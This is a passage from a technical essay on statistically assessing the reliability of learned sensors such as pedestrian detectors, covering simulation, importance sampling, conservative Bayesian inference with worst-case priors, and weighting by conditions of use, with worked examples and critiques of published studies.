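real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of real misses that the simulator fails to reproduce.

Only the pairs provide evidence about the last term. If 1,000 pairs contain no such miss, the term's 95% upper bound is about 3 in 1,000, even with a million extra simulations. That is the same bound that 1,000 real encounters without a miss would give on their own.

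A single miss can be even more misleading. If the detector misses one person in 3,000 real encounters and misses only that same person in the simulated copies, the calculated correlation is exactly 1, and the formula gives an unlimited gain based on one event.

Robot trials show the same difficulty in a milder form. When Badithela and colleagues tested a second control program from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the robot succeeded more consistently and the correlation fell to −0.05. Simulation then didn't reduce the number of real trials needed, because it couldn't predict the small differences that remained.

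On public roads, testers prevent the worst failures. *TreeIRL* (2025), a study of a planner for self-driving cars, notes that its road tests will always record zero collisions because the safety driver takes over first, so it counts takeovers and uncomfortable braking instead. For the pedestrian detector, testers could record the distance at which it first finds each person. Paired simulations might make the estimate of the average distance much more precise, but that average could be 60 metres whether the detector misses 1 person in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave measures of rare, extreme results to future work.

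### Making rare scenarios common

Importance sampling tackles a different problem, the waste of simulating thousands of easy encounters to reach one hard one. The testers draw encounters from a distribution *q(x)* that contains more dangerous cases than the operational profile *OP(x)*. They then weight the failures to undo the over-representation, as the assessor did with the suspicious encounters in the fleet's log:

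estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ fail(x) · OP(x)/q(x).

Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in 1 of every 2,000 real encounters. If 10,000 simulations matched that rate, about five would include such a child. The testers instead stage this event in half of the 10,000 runs, and the detector misses 500 of the 5,000 children. Each miss is given a weight of (1/2,000)/(1/2), or 1/1,000, so the 500 misses count as half a miss in 10,000 encounters. This adds 1 miss per 20,000 encounters to the overall rate.

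This estimate is also unbiased for any *q(x)* that covers the possible failures (*Flow to Rare Events*, 2024). With a strictly limited number of runs, however, it may not converge to an accurate value (*Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, 2024).

More simulated runs can't correct a wrong operational profile. If children actually run out in 1 of every 200 encounters, these cases add 1 miss per 2,000 encounters, which is ten times the estimate and half of the detector's allowance. Testers can't detect the error from the simulation, because they supplied the frequency themselves. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), an early application to self-driving cars, therefore defines the failure probability relative to an assumed distribution of traffic.

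The extremes of that distribution matter most. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) simulated traffic with two models of how drivers vary their acceleration. A Gaussian model, in which extreme values are very rare, produced significantly too few crashes. A power-law model, in which they are less rare, produced crash rates statistically consistent with real ones.

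Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used importance sampling to test the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe. They built simulated traffic from records of human driving, made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, and reweighted the results to correct for this. They estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Ordinary simulation would also have found many crashes at that rate. Importance sampling is more useful for a car that crashes about as rarely as people do, but the estimate then depends more heavily on how well the simulated traffic reproduces rare behaviour.

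The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), adjusts its simulated traffic to match crash statistics by changing how often drivers make each kind of error. It assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes the error causes. This calibration can correct how often people behave dangerously in the simulation but not how a child between parked cars looks to the camera, and an assessor of a learned sensor has to justify both.

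### The call for a statistical foundation

Developers often test chosen situations, such as a pedestrian crossing behind a bus, instead of accumulating miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that developers who test this way can't yet tell when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than ordinary driving does, or how the simulator's fidelity affects the result.

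The remaining risk depends on the probability of failure in each type of scenario and on how often that type occurs in use. Testers can't get either number from a record that shows only which scenarios they have covered, so covering every scenario on a list doesn't establish the remaining risk.

Chosen scenarios also do not always find important faults sooner than randomly drawn encounters. Suppose developers run 100 tests on each of 100 types of scenario, and the detector has a fault in only one type. If that type makes up 1 in 1,000 real encounters, 10,000 randomly drawn encounters would include it only about 10 times, so the chosen scenarios are more likely to expose the fault. If it makes up 1 in 10, the random encounters would include it about 1,000 times and are more likely to expose the fault. Fixing many faults may also achieve little if they rarely cause a failure in use. Zhao and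 colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

To assess the simulator's fidelity, they propose checking whether estimates from real and simulated tests are likely to lie within a stated tolerance of each other. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The rates must be within two percentage points of each other with 95% confidence, but the calculated probability is 83%, so the simulator fails. An improved version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes. A further 50,000 runs give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

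That interval describes the simulated rate and leaves out the two-point tolerance, which is 20 times the miss rate claimed for the pedestrian detector. A much tighter tolerance would require far more real encounters. When failures are rare, a bad simulator can also pass the check. If the detector has no misses in 500 real encounters and 2,000 simulated ones, the two estimates agree perfectly, but the simulator may still be unable to reproduce the failures that matter.

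Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They regard a failed check as good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample unrepresentative, but they don't treat a pass as proof that the simulator is accurate. That would also require evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well its developers built it. Zhao and colleagues leave the Bayesian argument for combining that evidence with test results to future work. For now, simulated successes are therefore easier to defend as grounds for the prior confidence *θ* than as additional trials.

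## Combining prior confidence with trial results

The assessor now has a prior confidence *θ* that the pedestrian detector meets its engineering goal, based on the development record and perhaps simulation, and a count of misses in real encounters. Bayes' rule can combine the two, but it requires a prior distribution over all possible miss rates. *θ* fixes only the total probability of rates at or below 1 miss in 10,000, so the assessor has to decide how to handle the rest of the distribution.

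### What a full prior adds

Suppose two assessors are both 90% sure that the detector meets its goal, and assign that 90% to a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. The first spreads the other 10% evenly over all higher miss rates, which looks neutral. The second puts it just above the claimed bound of 1 in 1,000. After two encounters without a miss, the first assessor is 96% confident that the detector meets the bound, while the second needs 830 such encounters to reach 95%.

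The even spread puts most of the doubt on very poor detectors, with half of it on those that miss more than half of pedestrians and 99% on those that miss more than 1 in 100. A few encounters would usually expose a detector that bad, so the doubt disappears almost at once. But nobody had argued that a detector that falls short of its goal would fall so far short, so the even spread isn't a neutral choice.

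Standard priors have the same problem. A uniform prior treats all miss rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. Both are meant to express ignorance, but if the detector misses no one, reaching 95% confidence in the bound takes 2,994 encounters with the uniform prior and about 1,920 with the Jeffreys prior, over a third fewer.

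The shape of the prior matters less as failures accumulate, because the data then largely determine the estimated failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* reports that, for self-driving cars, the Jeffreys prior requires 18% fewer miles than the uniform prior after one death, but only 1% fewer after 43. Trials of safety-critical sensors usually end with few failures or none, so the assumptions the assessor added to complete the prior can determine the result.

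### Finding the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids these added assumptions. It uses only *θ*, the engineering goal *ε* and the lower limit, written *p*ₗ. If X is the unknown failure probability, the assessor's beliefs are

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ pₗ) = 1.

Infinitely many prior distributions satisfy both conditions. The method updates each one with the trial results and reports the lowest resulting posterior confidence.

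Nobody has to check the distributions one by one, because a theorem identifies the worst. Zhao and colleagues proved it in their 2019 study of road testing, and extended the work in 2020. Suppose the detector misses *k* pedestrians in *n* independent encounters. For any claimed bound *p* above *ε*, the lowest posterior confidence that the detector meets the bound is

θ · L(x₁) / [θ · L(x₁) + (1 − θ) · L(x₂)], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

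L(x) is the probability of the observed sequence of hits and misses if the miss rate is *x*. The rate *x*₁ is the value between *p*ₗ and *ε* at which the results would be least likely, and *x*₂ is the value above *p* at which they would be most likely. The worst prior therefore places probability *θ* on a good detector with miss rate *x*₁ and 1 − *θ* on a bad detector with miss rate *x*₂.

The proof starts from any permitted prior and makes it worse in three steps:

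1. Divide the possible miss rates into those up to *ε*, those between *ε* and *p*, and those above *p*. In each range, a single suitably chosen rate can replace the whole spread without changing the posterior confidence.
2. Rates between *ε* and *p* meet the bound, so they count in favour of the claim. The assessor's beliefs don't require any probability there, and moving it above *p* always lowers the posterior confidence. The middle range therefore ends up empty.
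3. Move the remaining good point to where it explains the results worst, and the bad point to where it explains them best.

*Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) proves more generally that the worst prior needs only one point for each range to which the assessor has assigned a probability. Here the assessor has assigned *θ* to the rates up to *ε* and 1 − *θ* to those above it, which gives two points. Strictly, the bad point lies just above *p*, not on it, so the worst prior is a limit of permitted priors, but this makes no practical difference.

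When the detector misses no one, *L*(*x*) is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which falls as *x* rises. In the worst case, a good detector therefore has a miss rate of exactly *ε*, just meeting the goal, and a bad detector has a miss rate of *p*, just breaking the bound. These miss rates are as close together as the assessor's beliefs allow, which makes the two detectors hardest to tell apart in the trial.

### How prior confidence changes the length of the trial

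To find how many encounters without a miss are necessary for a posterior confidence of *c*, set the worst case equal to *c*:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ] = c.

Rearranging gives

[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ = [(1 − θ)/θ] · [c/(1 − c)].

The last step is to take logarithms. For small failure probabilities, ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)] is close to p − ε, so

n ≈ [ln((1 − θ)/θ) + ln(c/(1 − c))] / (p − ε).

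The first logarithm is the log odds against the goal before the trial, and the second is the log odds that the assessor wants in favour of the claim afterwards. For the pedestrian detector, *p* − *ε* is 0.001 − 0.0001, or 0.0009. With *θ* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.95, the trial needs (−2.20 + 2.94) / 0.0009, or about 830 encounters.

| Basis for 95% confidence in at most 1 miss in 1,000 | Encounters without a miss |
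|---|---|
| Conservative inference, *θ* = 0.9 | 830 |
| Conservative inference, *θ* = 0.5 | 3,270 |
| Conservative inference, *θ* = 0.1 | 5,710 |
| Classical test, no prior | 2,995 |

Conservative inference and the classical test require the same number of encounters when *θ* is about 0.56. The track record of comparable detectors also supports this value if the ten abandoned detectors are counted as failures, so an assessor who counts them this way cannot use the record to shorten the trial.

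The two kinds of 95% still mean different things, and only the conservative one depends on *θ* being right. A trial of 830 encounters is not a severe test by itself, because a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would pass it 44% of the time. But the assessor is already 90% confident from the development record, so the trial only has to halve the remaining doubt, from 10% to 5%. If the record justified a *θ* of only 0.5, the same 830 clean encounters would leave the assessor 68% confident, and a *θ* of 0.1 would result in 19% confidence.

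The short trial benefits the developers because a detector that exactly meets the engineering goal has a 92% chance of completing 830 encounters without a miss, compared with a 74% chance of passing the classical trial.

An assessor can shorten the trial further by justifying a more detailed prior. Suppose there is good evidence that half of the 10% doubt concerns detectors that miss more than 1 pedestrian in 100, perhaps because half of the failed projects in the track record were that bad. The worst prior then has three points, at miss rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 210 encounters instead of 830. Salako and Muhammad prove that as the assessor assigns probabilities to ever narrower ranges, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a full prior. But each added probability needs its own evidence, and a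 convenient guess would bring back the problem that the method is meant to avoid.

### The effect of one miss

Suppose the detector handles 830 encounters correctly and then misses a pedestrian in the next one. If the lower limit *p*ₗ is 1 in 100,000, the assessor's worst-case confidence falls from 95% to 17%.

Confidence falls this far because the miss changes which prior is worst. Before the miss, a good detector under the worst prior only just met the goal. Now it is the best detector the assessor considers possible, one that misses only 1 pedestrian in 100,000, because that detector is the least likely to produce a miss. A bad detector that misses 1 in 1,000 is about a hundred times more likely to miss someone on a given encounter, so the miss is strong evidence that the detector is bad.

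The general formula for the number of encounters, including the misses, is

n ≈ k + [k · ln(p/x₁) + ln((1 − θ)/θ) + ln(c/(1 − c))] / (p − x₁).

After one miss, *x*₁ is the lower limit in this example, and the total needed is about (4.61 + 0.75) / 0.00099, or 5,400 encounters. The detector therefore has to handle about 4,570 more without another miss to restore the assessor's confidence.

The table below compares the methods for a claim of at most 1 miss in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The uniform prior gives almost the same figures as the classical test.

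| Misses | Classical test or uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Conservative inference, *θ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 1,920 | 830 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 3,910 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 5,530 | 10,060 |

A high prior confidence reduces the number of encounters needed by more than 2,000 if the detector misses no one, but a single miss eliminates that reduction. After two misses, the conservative assessor needs far more encounters than someone who ignored the development record. This happens because the assessor has stated how likely the detector is to meet the goal but not by what margin, so the worst-case calculation assumes whichever margin gives the least confidence after the trial. The development record itself has not become evidence against the detector.

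The lower limit now matters too. With the more cautious value of 1 in 10 million, the number of encounters required after one miss rises from 5,400 to about 9,950, and with 1 in a billion it rises to about 14,600. Each tenfold reduction in the limit adds about 2,300 encounters. It is better to record the limit before the trial starts, because after a miss it would be tempting to choose a value that still supports the claim.

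A miss lowers confidence in a claim less when there was already more evidence than the claim needed. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 6,000 encounters, worst-case confidence in the bound of 1 in 1,000 is still 97%. Assessors who expect an occasional miss can plan a longer trial from the start.

Some assessors may instead use a long clean record to support a stricter claim. With *θ* at 0.9, about 7,470 clean encounters support a bound of 1 in 5,000. After one miss, the assessor would need about 12,200 more encounters to make that claim again. Zhao and colleagues show that for claims very close to the engineering goal, the number of extra encounters levels off at 1/*ε*, which is 10,000 here. This limit doesn't depend on *θ* or the required confidence.

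Developers will often want to repair the fault and begin a new trial. If the assessor ignored the miss and kept *θ* at 0.9, the repaired detector would need only 830 clean encounters instead of 4,570. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an earlier finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to count the failure and the earlier successes, and assume the repair made no difference, than to start again. Whether the earlier encounters still apply to a changed model is a separate question.

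### Published figures for self-driving cars

The 2019 and 2020 studies both apply the theorem to RAND's calculation of how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They use an engineering goal a hundred times stricter than the human death rate and a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. For 95% confidence, the cars must drive 69 million miles without a death if *θ* is 0.9 and 476 million if *θ* is 0.1, compared with 275 million in RAND's classical calculation.

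The saving depends on justifying 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests that such confidence could come from simple safety systems that don't rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify those by conventional methods. A learned pedestrian detector lacks this basis for confidence, so the car's *θ* of 0.9 can't simply be applied to the sensor.

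One death changes the result much more than it does in a classical calculation. With *θ* at 0.9, it raises the requirement for matching human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, whereas the classical test requires about 435 million after one death.

The 2019 and 2020 studies also compare the methods for two stricter claims. For reference, the human rate is 10.9 deaths per billion miles.

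| Method | Miles to claim 8.72 deaths per billion miles, after 43 deaths | Miles to claim 4.12 deaths per billion miles, after 1 death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4.97 billion | 0.24 billion |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 0.95 billion |
| Conservative inference, *θ* = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The classical row isn't comparable with the others. It gives the distance at which an *observed* rate of 8.72 or 4.12 would be significantly below the human rate of 10.9. The Bayesian rows give the distance needed to show that the cars' *true* rate is below 8.72 or 4.12, which is harder. A classical 95% bound on the true rate would take about 6.4 billion and 1.15 billion miles, the same as with the uniform prior. Conservative inference therefore requires about 12 times as many miles as the classical method after 43 deaths, and about three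 times as many after one. In the published table, the factor appears to be 16 in both cases.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the very low limit of 10⁻¹⁵. If the limit were 10⁻¹¹, the requirement after one death would fall from 3.88 billion miles to about 1.65 billion. Zhao and colleagues argue that some limit must exist because even a car with perfect software can have a fatal tyre or engine failure, but this reasoning does not establish any particular value.

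Salako and Muhammad (2025) show how much their results depend on the shape of the uniform prior. They kept only three facts about it: the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. They calculated how much testing a program needs to give 99% confidence that it would handle its next 46 demands. With the full uniform prior, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. With the least favourable prior that fits the three facts, it must handle 46,861. After nine failures, the totals are 46,239 and 245,460, so the gap narrows from tenfold to about fivefold.

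These trials are so long partly because the uniform prior gives the program only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An assessor with real grounds for confidence would start with a much higher probability. Even so, nine-tenths of the testing that the conservative assessor requires before the first failure replaces assumptions built into the uniform prior without evidence.

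### Claims stricter than the engineering goal

If the detector handles a million encounters without a miss, a classical test would support an upper bound on the miss rate of about 3 in a million. But a conservative assessor whose only beliefs are *θ*, *ε* and the lower limit would have no confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 20,000.

The theorem gives a posterior confidence of zero for any bound below *ε*, however long the trial, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow a prior that rules out such a bound. An assessor who is 90% sure that the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 could also be certain that it misses more than 1 in 20,000. A prior that places the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 gives zero probability to a miss rate of 1 in 20,000 or lower, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

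Supporting a bound slightly weaker than the goal is possible but requires many encounters, because *p* − *ε* is in the denominator of the formula. The table below shows how many encounters without a miss are needed for 95% confidence when *θ* is 0.9.

| Claimed bound | Conservative inference | Classical test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000 | 830 | 2,995 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 1,870 | 5,990 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 7,470 | 14,980 |
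| 1.1 in 10,000 | 74,700 | 27,230 |
| 0.5 in 10,000 | Impossible | 59,910 |

For bounds stricter than about 1 in 7,500, the classical test is shorter even though the assessor is 90% sure that the detector meets its goal. Developers who aim for exactly the rate they must demonstrate therefore get little benefit from a good development record.

An assessor who justified another prior belief could use a long trial to support a stricter claim. For example, if the assessor also had grounds for 50% confidence that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000, the worst prior could no longer place the full 90% probability on a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The new belief would need its own evidence, collected independently of the trial.

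### A different worst case for each question

An assessor might want to know the expected miss rate instead of the probability that the detector meets a bound. The expected miss rate is also the probability that the detector will miss the next pedestrian. Both questions use the same beliefs about *θ*, *ε* and the lower limit, but their worst priors differ.

Suppose a detector has had 100 encounters without a miss and *θ* is 0.9. For confidence in the bound, the worst case is a bad detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, because it is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. Such a detector adds little to the expected miss rate, so the worst case for that measure is a bad detector that misses about 1 pedestrian in 96. This is often enough to raise the average a great deal, but not so often that the detector would almost certainly have missed a pedestrian in 100 encounters.

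| Prior | Confidence that the bound holds | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for confidence in the bound | 91% | 1 in 5,500 |
| Worst for the expected miss rate | 96% | 1 in 2,000 |

An assessor who used the second prior to judge the bound would stop after 100 encounters with an apparent confidence of 96%, when the evidence supports only 91%. Using the first prior to estimate the miss rate would make the detector look nearly three times as reliable as the evidence can guarantee. Both answers would be too optimistic, even though each prior comes with a proof that it is conservative.

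*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* demonstrates both errors and warns that misusing a worst-case prior always leads to unjustified optimism unless the two worst-case priors coincide. An assurance case that makes several claims about a sensor therefore needs a separate calculation for each one. Salako and Muhammad describe conservatism as relative for this reason. Whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the observations, the assessor's beliefs and the statistical model.

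### Is the worst prior anyone's belief?

No engineer believes the worst prior, which allows the pedestrian detector to miss either 1 person in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 and rules out every rate in between. It also depends on the trial results, because a single miss changes the lower rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A prior should express what someone believed before the trial, so choosing one after seeing the results looks like cheating, even if the purpose is caution.

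Salako and Muhammad accept that an assessor can't choose to be this sceptical in advance, since nobody knows the results yet. They reply that the assessor doesn't need to hold the worst prior. It is enough that someone could have held it without contradicting the evidence, and that this person's doubts after the trial would then have been justified. The assessor's actual belief is the whole set of priors that satisfy the stated conditions.

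Suppose a thousand assessors accept the same *θ*, *ε* and lower limit but disagree about everything else. Each writes down a full prior before the trial and afterwards only updates it by Bayes' rule. The method reports a figure that none of their answers can fall below. Which assessor is the most pessimistic may depend on the results.

This answers the charge of cheating, but it makes a result of 95% the minimum confidence for everyone who accepts the stated beliefs, and many of them would be more confident. The most favourable prior puts the remaining 10% between the goal and the bound, which gives 100% confidence before the trial begins. If the worst case is good enough, the assessor can accept the detector without settling the disagreement. Otherwise, the result shows only that the evidence is too weak, and the detector may still be excellent.

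A related complaint is that the method is too pessimistic after a failure, because a single miss reduces the worst-case confidence to zero if the lower limit is zero. In the 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad call this complaint misguided, because the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. A zero means that the assessor has not yet ruled out some very unfavourable possibility, and the assessor can use the result to identify what evidence would rule it out. This is a good defence of the calculation, but it is of little help to an assessor who has to decide about a detector now and has no data for setting a lower limit.

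The guarantee also holds only for the evidence and statistical model used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad discuss Popov's comparison of two Bayesian assessments of a self-driving car. One modelled the car's different operating modes, while the other used conservative Bayesian inference but treated all driving alike. The second was sometimes more optimistic. The theorem gives the worst prior for a single, constant failure probability, so it doesn't guarantee a conservative result when an assessor knows that the detector performs differently by day and by night but pools the encounters.

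## Weighting the estimate by conditions of use

Since the failure probability depends on the operational profile, an assessor can group demands by condition and write it as a weighted sum,

failure probability = Σ wᵢ · λᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of demands that occur in condition *i* and λᵢ is the failure probability in that condition.

A hypothetical pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 5,000 in clear weather and 1 in 50 in fog. The table shows its expected misses over 100,000 encounters in two invented cities. The claimed bound of 1 in 1,000 allows 100 misses.

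| City | Encounters in fog | Misses in clear weather | Misses in fog | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | 2% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Harbour | 10% | 18 | 200 | 218 |

With the same software, the detector passes in the inland city and fails in the harbour city. The threshold between passing and failing is reached when fog's share of encounters is about 4%. The weights have to be shares of encounters, so weather records alone can't show whether a city is above or below that threshold. They count hours of fog, and people may walk less when it is foggy.

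A language model's estimated reliability also depends on the assumed conditions of use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o under three assumed mixes of two reading tests, on which it scored about 91% and 55%. If the harder test represents 10% of use, the average score is 87%, and if it represents 90%, the average is 59%. The mix made much less difference for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that these mixes were illustrative, not measured.

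### Matching the trial to the use

An assessor can pool encounters from all conditions if the trial samples them at random from the operational profile. The chance of a miss on each encounter is then the weighted sum, and the usual formulas apply. Pooling can bias the estimate when the mix of conditions in the trial differs from the mix in use.

Suppose a better detector completes 2,995 encounters in the inland city without a miss, which supports the bound of 1 in 1,000 there. Only about 60 of those encounters were in fog, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate in fog is 4.9%. In the harbour city, where a tenth of encounters are in fog, that rate alone would produce 1 miss in about 205 encounters. For a trial without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure probability is roughly

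3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of trial encounters in condition *i*. The worst detector that could plausibly have passed the trial has all its failures in the condition that the trial tested least relative to its use. If the trial has the same mix as the use, every wᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/*n* and the bound is the familiar 3/*n*. For the harbour city, the assessor would need about 300 encounters in fog and 2,700 in clear weather, as well as grounds for treating inland fog and sea fog as the same condition.

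An assessor with prior confidence can instead run conservative Bayesian inference separately for each condition. In the inland city, bounds of 1 in 50 for fog and 6 in 10,000 for clear weather give an overall bound just below 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is 97.5% confident in each bound, confidence that both hold is at least 95%. With 90% prior confidence that the detector meets goals of 1 in 500 in fog and 1 in 10,000 in clear weather, reaching that confidence takes about 80 foggy encounters and 2,930 clear ones without a miss. The pooled calculation needed 830 in total, but its result applies to only one mix of weather. The assessor can reweight the two separate bounds for any mix, and in the harbour city they give an overall bound of about 1 in 390. The separate calculations assume that a clean record in clear weather gives no reason to doubt the detector in fog.

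### Dividing the inputs into cells

Weather is a coarse way of dividing up the inputs. Dong and colleagues propose a much finer division and illustrate it with a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. A model sorts points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green lights, and the assessor has to bound the probability that it misclassifies the next point. The method has four steps:

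1. Divide the square into cells small enough for each to contain only one true class. In the example, points of different classes are far enough apart to allow cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation replaces every data point with a smooth hump and averages the humps. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its frequency *w*ᵢ.
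3. Estimate the misclassification rate λᵢ in each cell by giving the model random points from the cell and counting wrong answers.
4. Multiply each cell's rate by its frequency and add up the products. The variances combine as

variance = Σ [λᵢ² · V(wᵢ) + wᵢ² · V(λᵢ) + V(wᵢ) · V(λᵢ)],

where V is the variance of an estimate. The 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

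The third step requires the true class of each cell. A labelled data point in the cell provides it. If the cell contains points of both classes, the method conservatively sets the cell's misclassification rate to 1. If the cell contains no data, the method takes the model's majority answer there as the true class.

Dong and colleagues assume that the data follow the operational profile, that the distance between classes can be estimated from the data, and that every cell has a single true class. They also assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that all the estimates of frequencies and misclassification rates are independent of one another.

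Balanced data violate the first assumption, and Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting them using expert knowledge or records from similar products. The independence assumption is harder to fix. In the example, the humps have a width parameter of 0.2, or 50 cells, so one data point raises the estimated frequency of thousands of cells together. Ignoring these correlations can make the variance much too small. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify and assume it largely to keep the mathematics tractable.

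The table shows their results for the Siemens data and two other artificial datasets.

| Data | Error on test data | Average over cells, equally weighted | Average weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens example, weighting raises the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049 because the two classes meet near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. The published upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The formula gives this bound only if 0.000004, published as the variance, is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

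Both bounds exclude the test error of 0.0180, which is a problem for the method. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, the test error estimates the same probability directly. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the model's robustness to small changes in its inputs. But a robust model can still be wrong, and in a cell without data, a model that always gives the wrong answer also wins the majority vote, so its estimated misclassification rate is zero. The results fit this explanation, since the test error is almost ten times the weighted estimate on the sparse data but only 1.5 times on the dense data. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails where the model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs there. Until someone has done that, an assessor has better grounds for relying on the test error.

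### Approximations for images

Images have far too many possible cells for anyone to test them all, so Dong and colleagues make several approximations:

- They estimate frequencies in a compressed space. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to reduce images to a few numbers and reconstruct them, describes each image with 8 or 16 values.
- They test only a random sample of cells, each centred on a reconstructed version of an image in the dataset, and take a weighted average of the results.
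- They estimate rare misclassifications by multilevel splitting, which moves towards failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages.
- They count only the uncertainty from sampling the cells, and treat the errors in the estimated frequencies and misclassification rates as negligible.

In a test on a simulated underwater robot, they also removed images showing more than one kind of object, but a pedestrian detector can't avoid such images.

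Sampling cells around existing images leaves out every kind of scene that the dataset lacks. The weighting also appears to count frequency twice. If the images follow the operational profile, a random sample already contains more of the common scenes, and the weights then increase their influence again. If 90% of the images are daytime scenes and 10% night scenes, with equal variety in each group, the night scenes would receive only about 1% of the total weight. For a dataset that follows the profile, a plain average over the sampled cells would be closer to the intended quantity.

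### CUBICS

Engineers can understand a separate estimate for "rain at night" more easily than one for a region of compressed image space. In *CUBICS* (2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp divide the conditions of use into situations, each a combination such as fog at dawn, and keep a separate belief about the sensor for each one. The beliefs use subjective logic, the same calculus that converted the traffic-cone counts into a belief of 0.956. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

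belief b = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief d = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The three numbers add up to one. The estimated success rate is b + a·u, where the base rate *a* is the value assumed before any evidence, usually one half. When *a* is one half, the estimate equals (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), the same formula used for the track record of 17 successes in 20 projects.

When the car's situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits each observation between the possible situations. If the weather is 80% likely to be clear and 20% likely to be foggy, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for clear weather and 0.2 to the record for fog. For the overall estimate, CUBICS weights each situation's success rate by how often that situation is expected to occur.

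Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 observations across eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on those rates. They then trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images labelled for weather and time of day, and tested it on 10,000 images kept separate from training. The table shows some of the results for detecting people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty *u* |
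|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

These are per-image counts rather than counts of failed encounters, but the separate estimates are still useful because the pooled figure does not show the weakness in fog.

Recall of 5 out of 22 in this foggy situation is not adequate, although Herd and colleagues use it as an example of apparently adequate recall that needs more testing. If the 22 outcomes are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 43%, and even the upper end is far below the pooled recall. The evidence is weaker if all 22 people appeared in a handful of images.

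### What "21 times more uncertainty" means

The weighted estimate of recall for people is 0.653, the same as the pooled estimate. The two must match because Herd and colleagues took the weights from the dataset itself. Weighting each situation's recall by its share of the people in the dataset adds the original counts back together.

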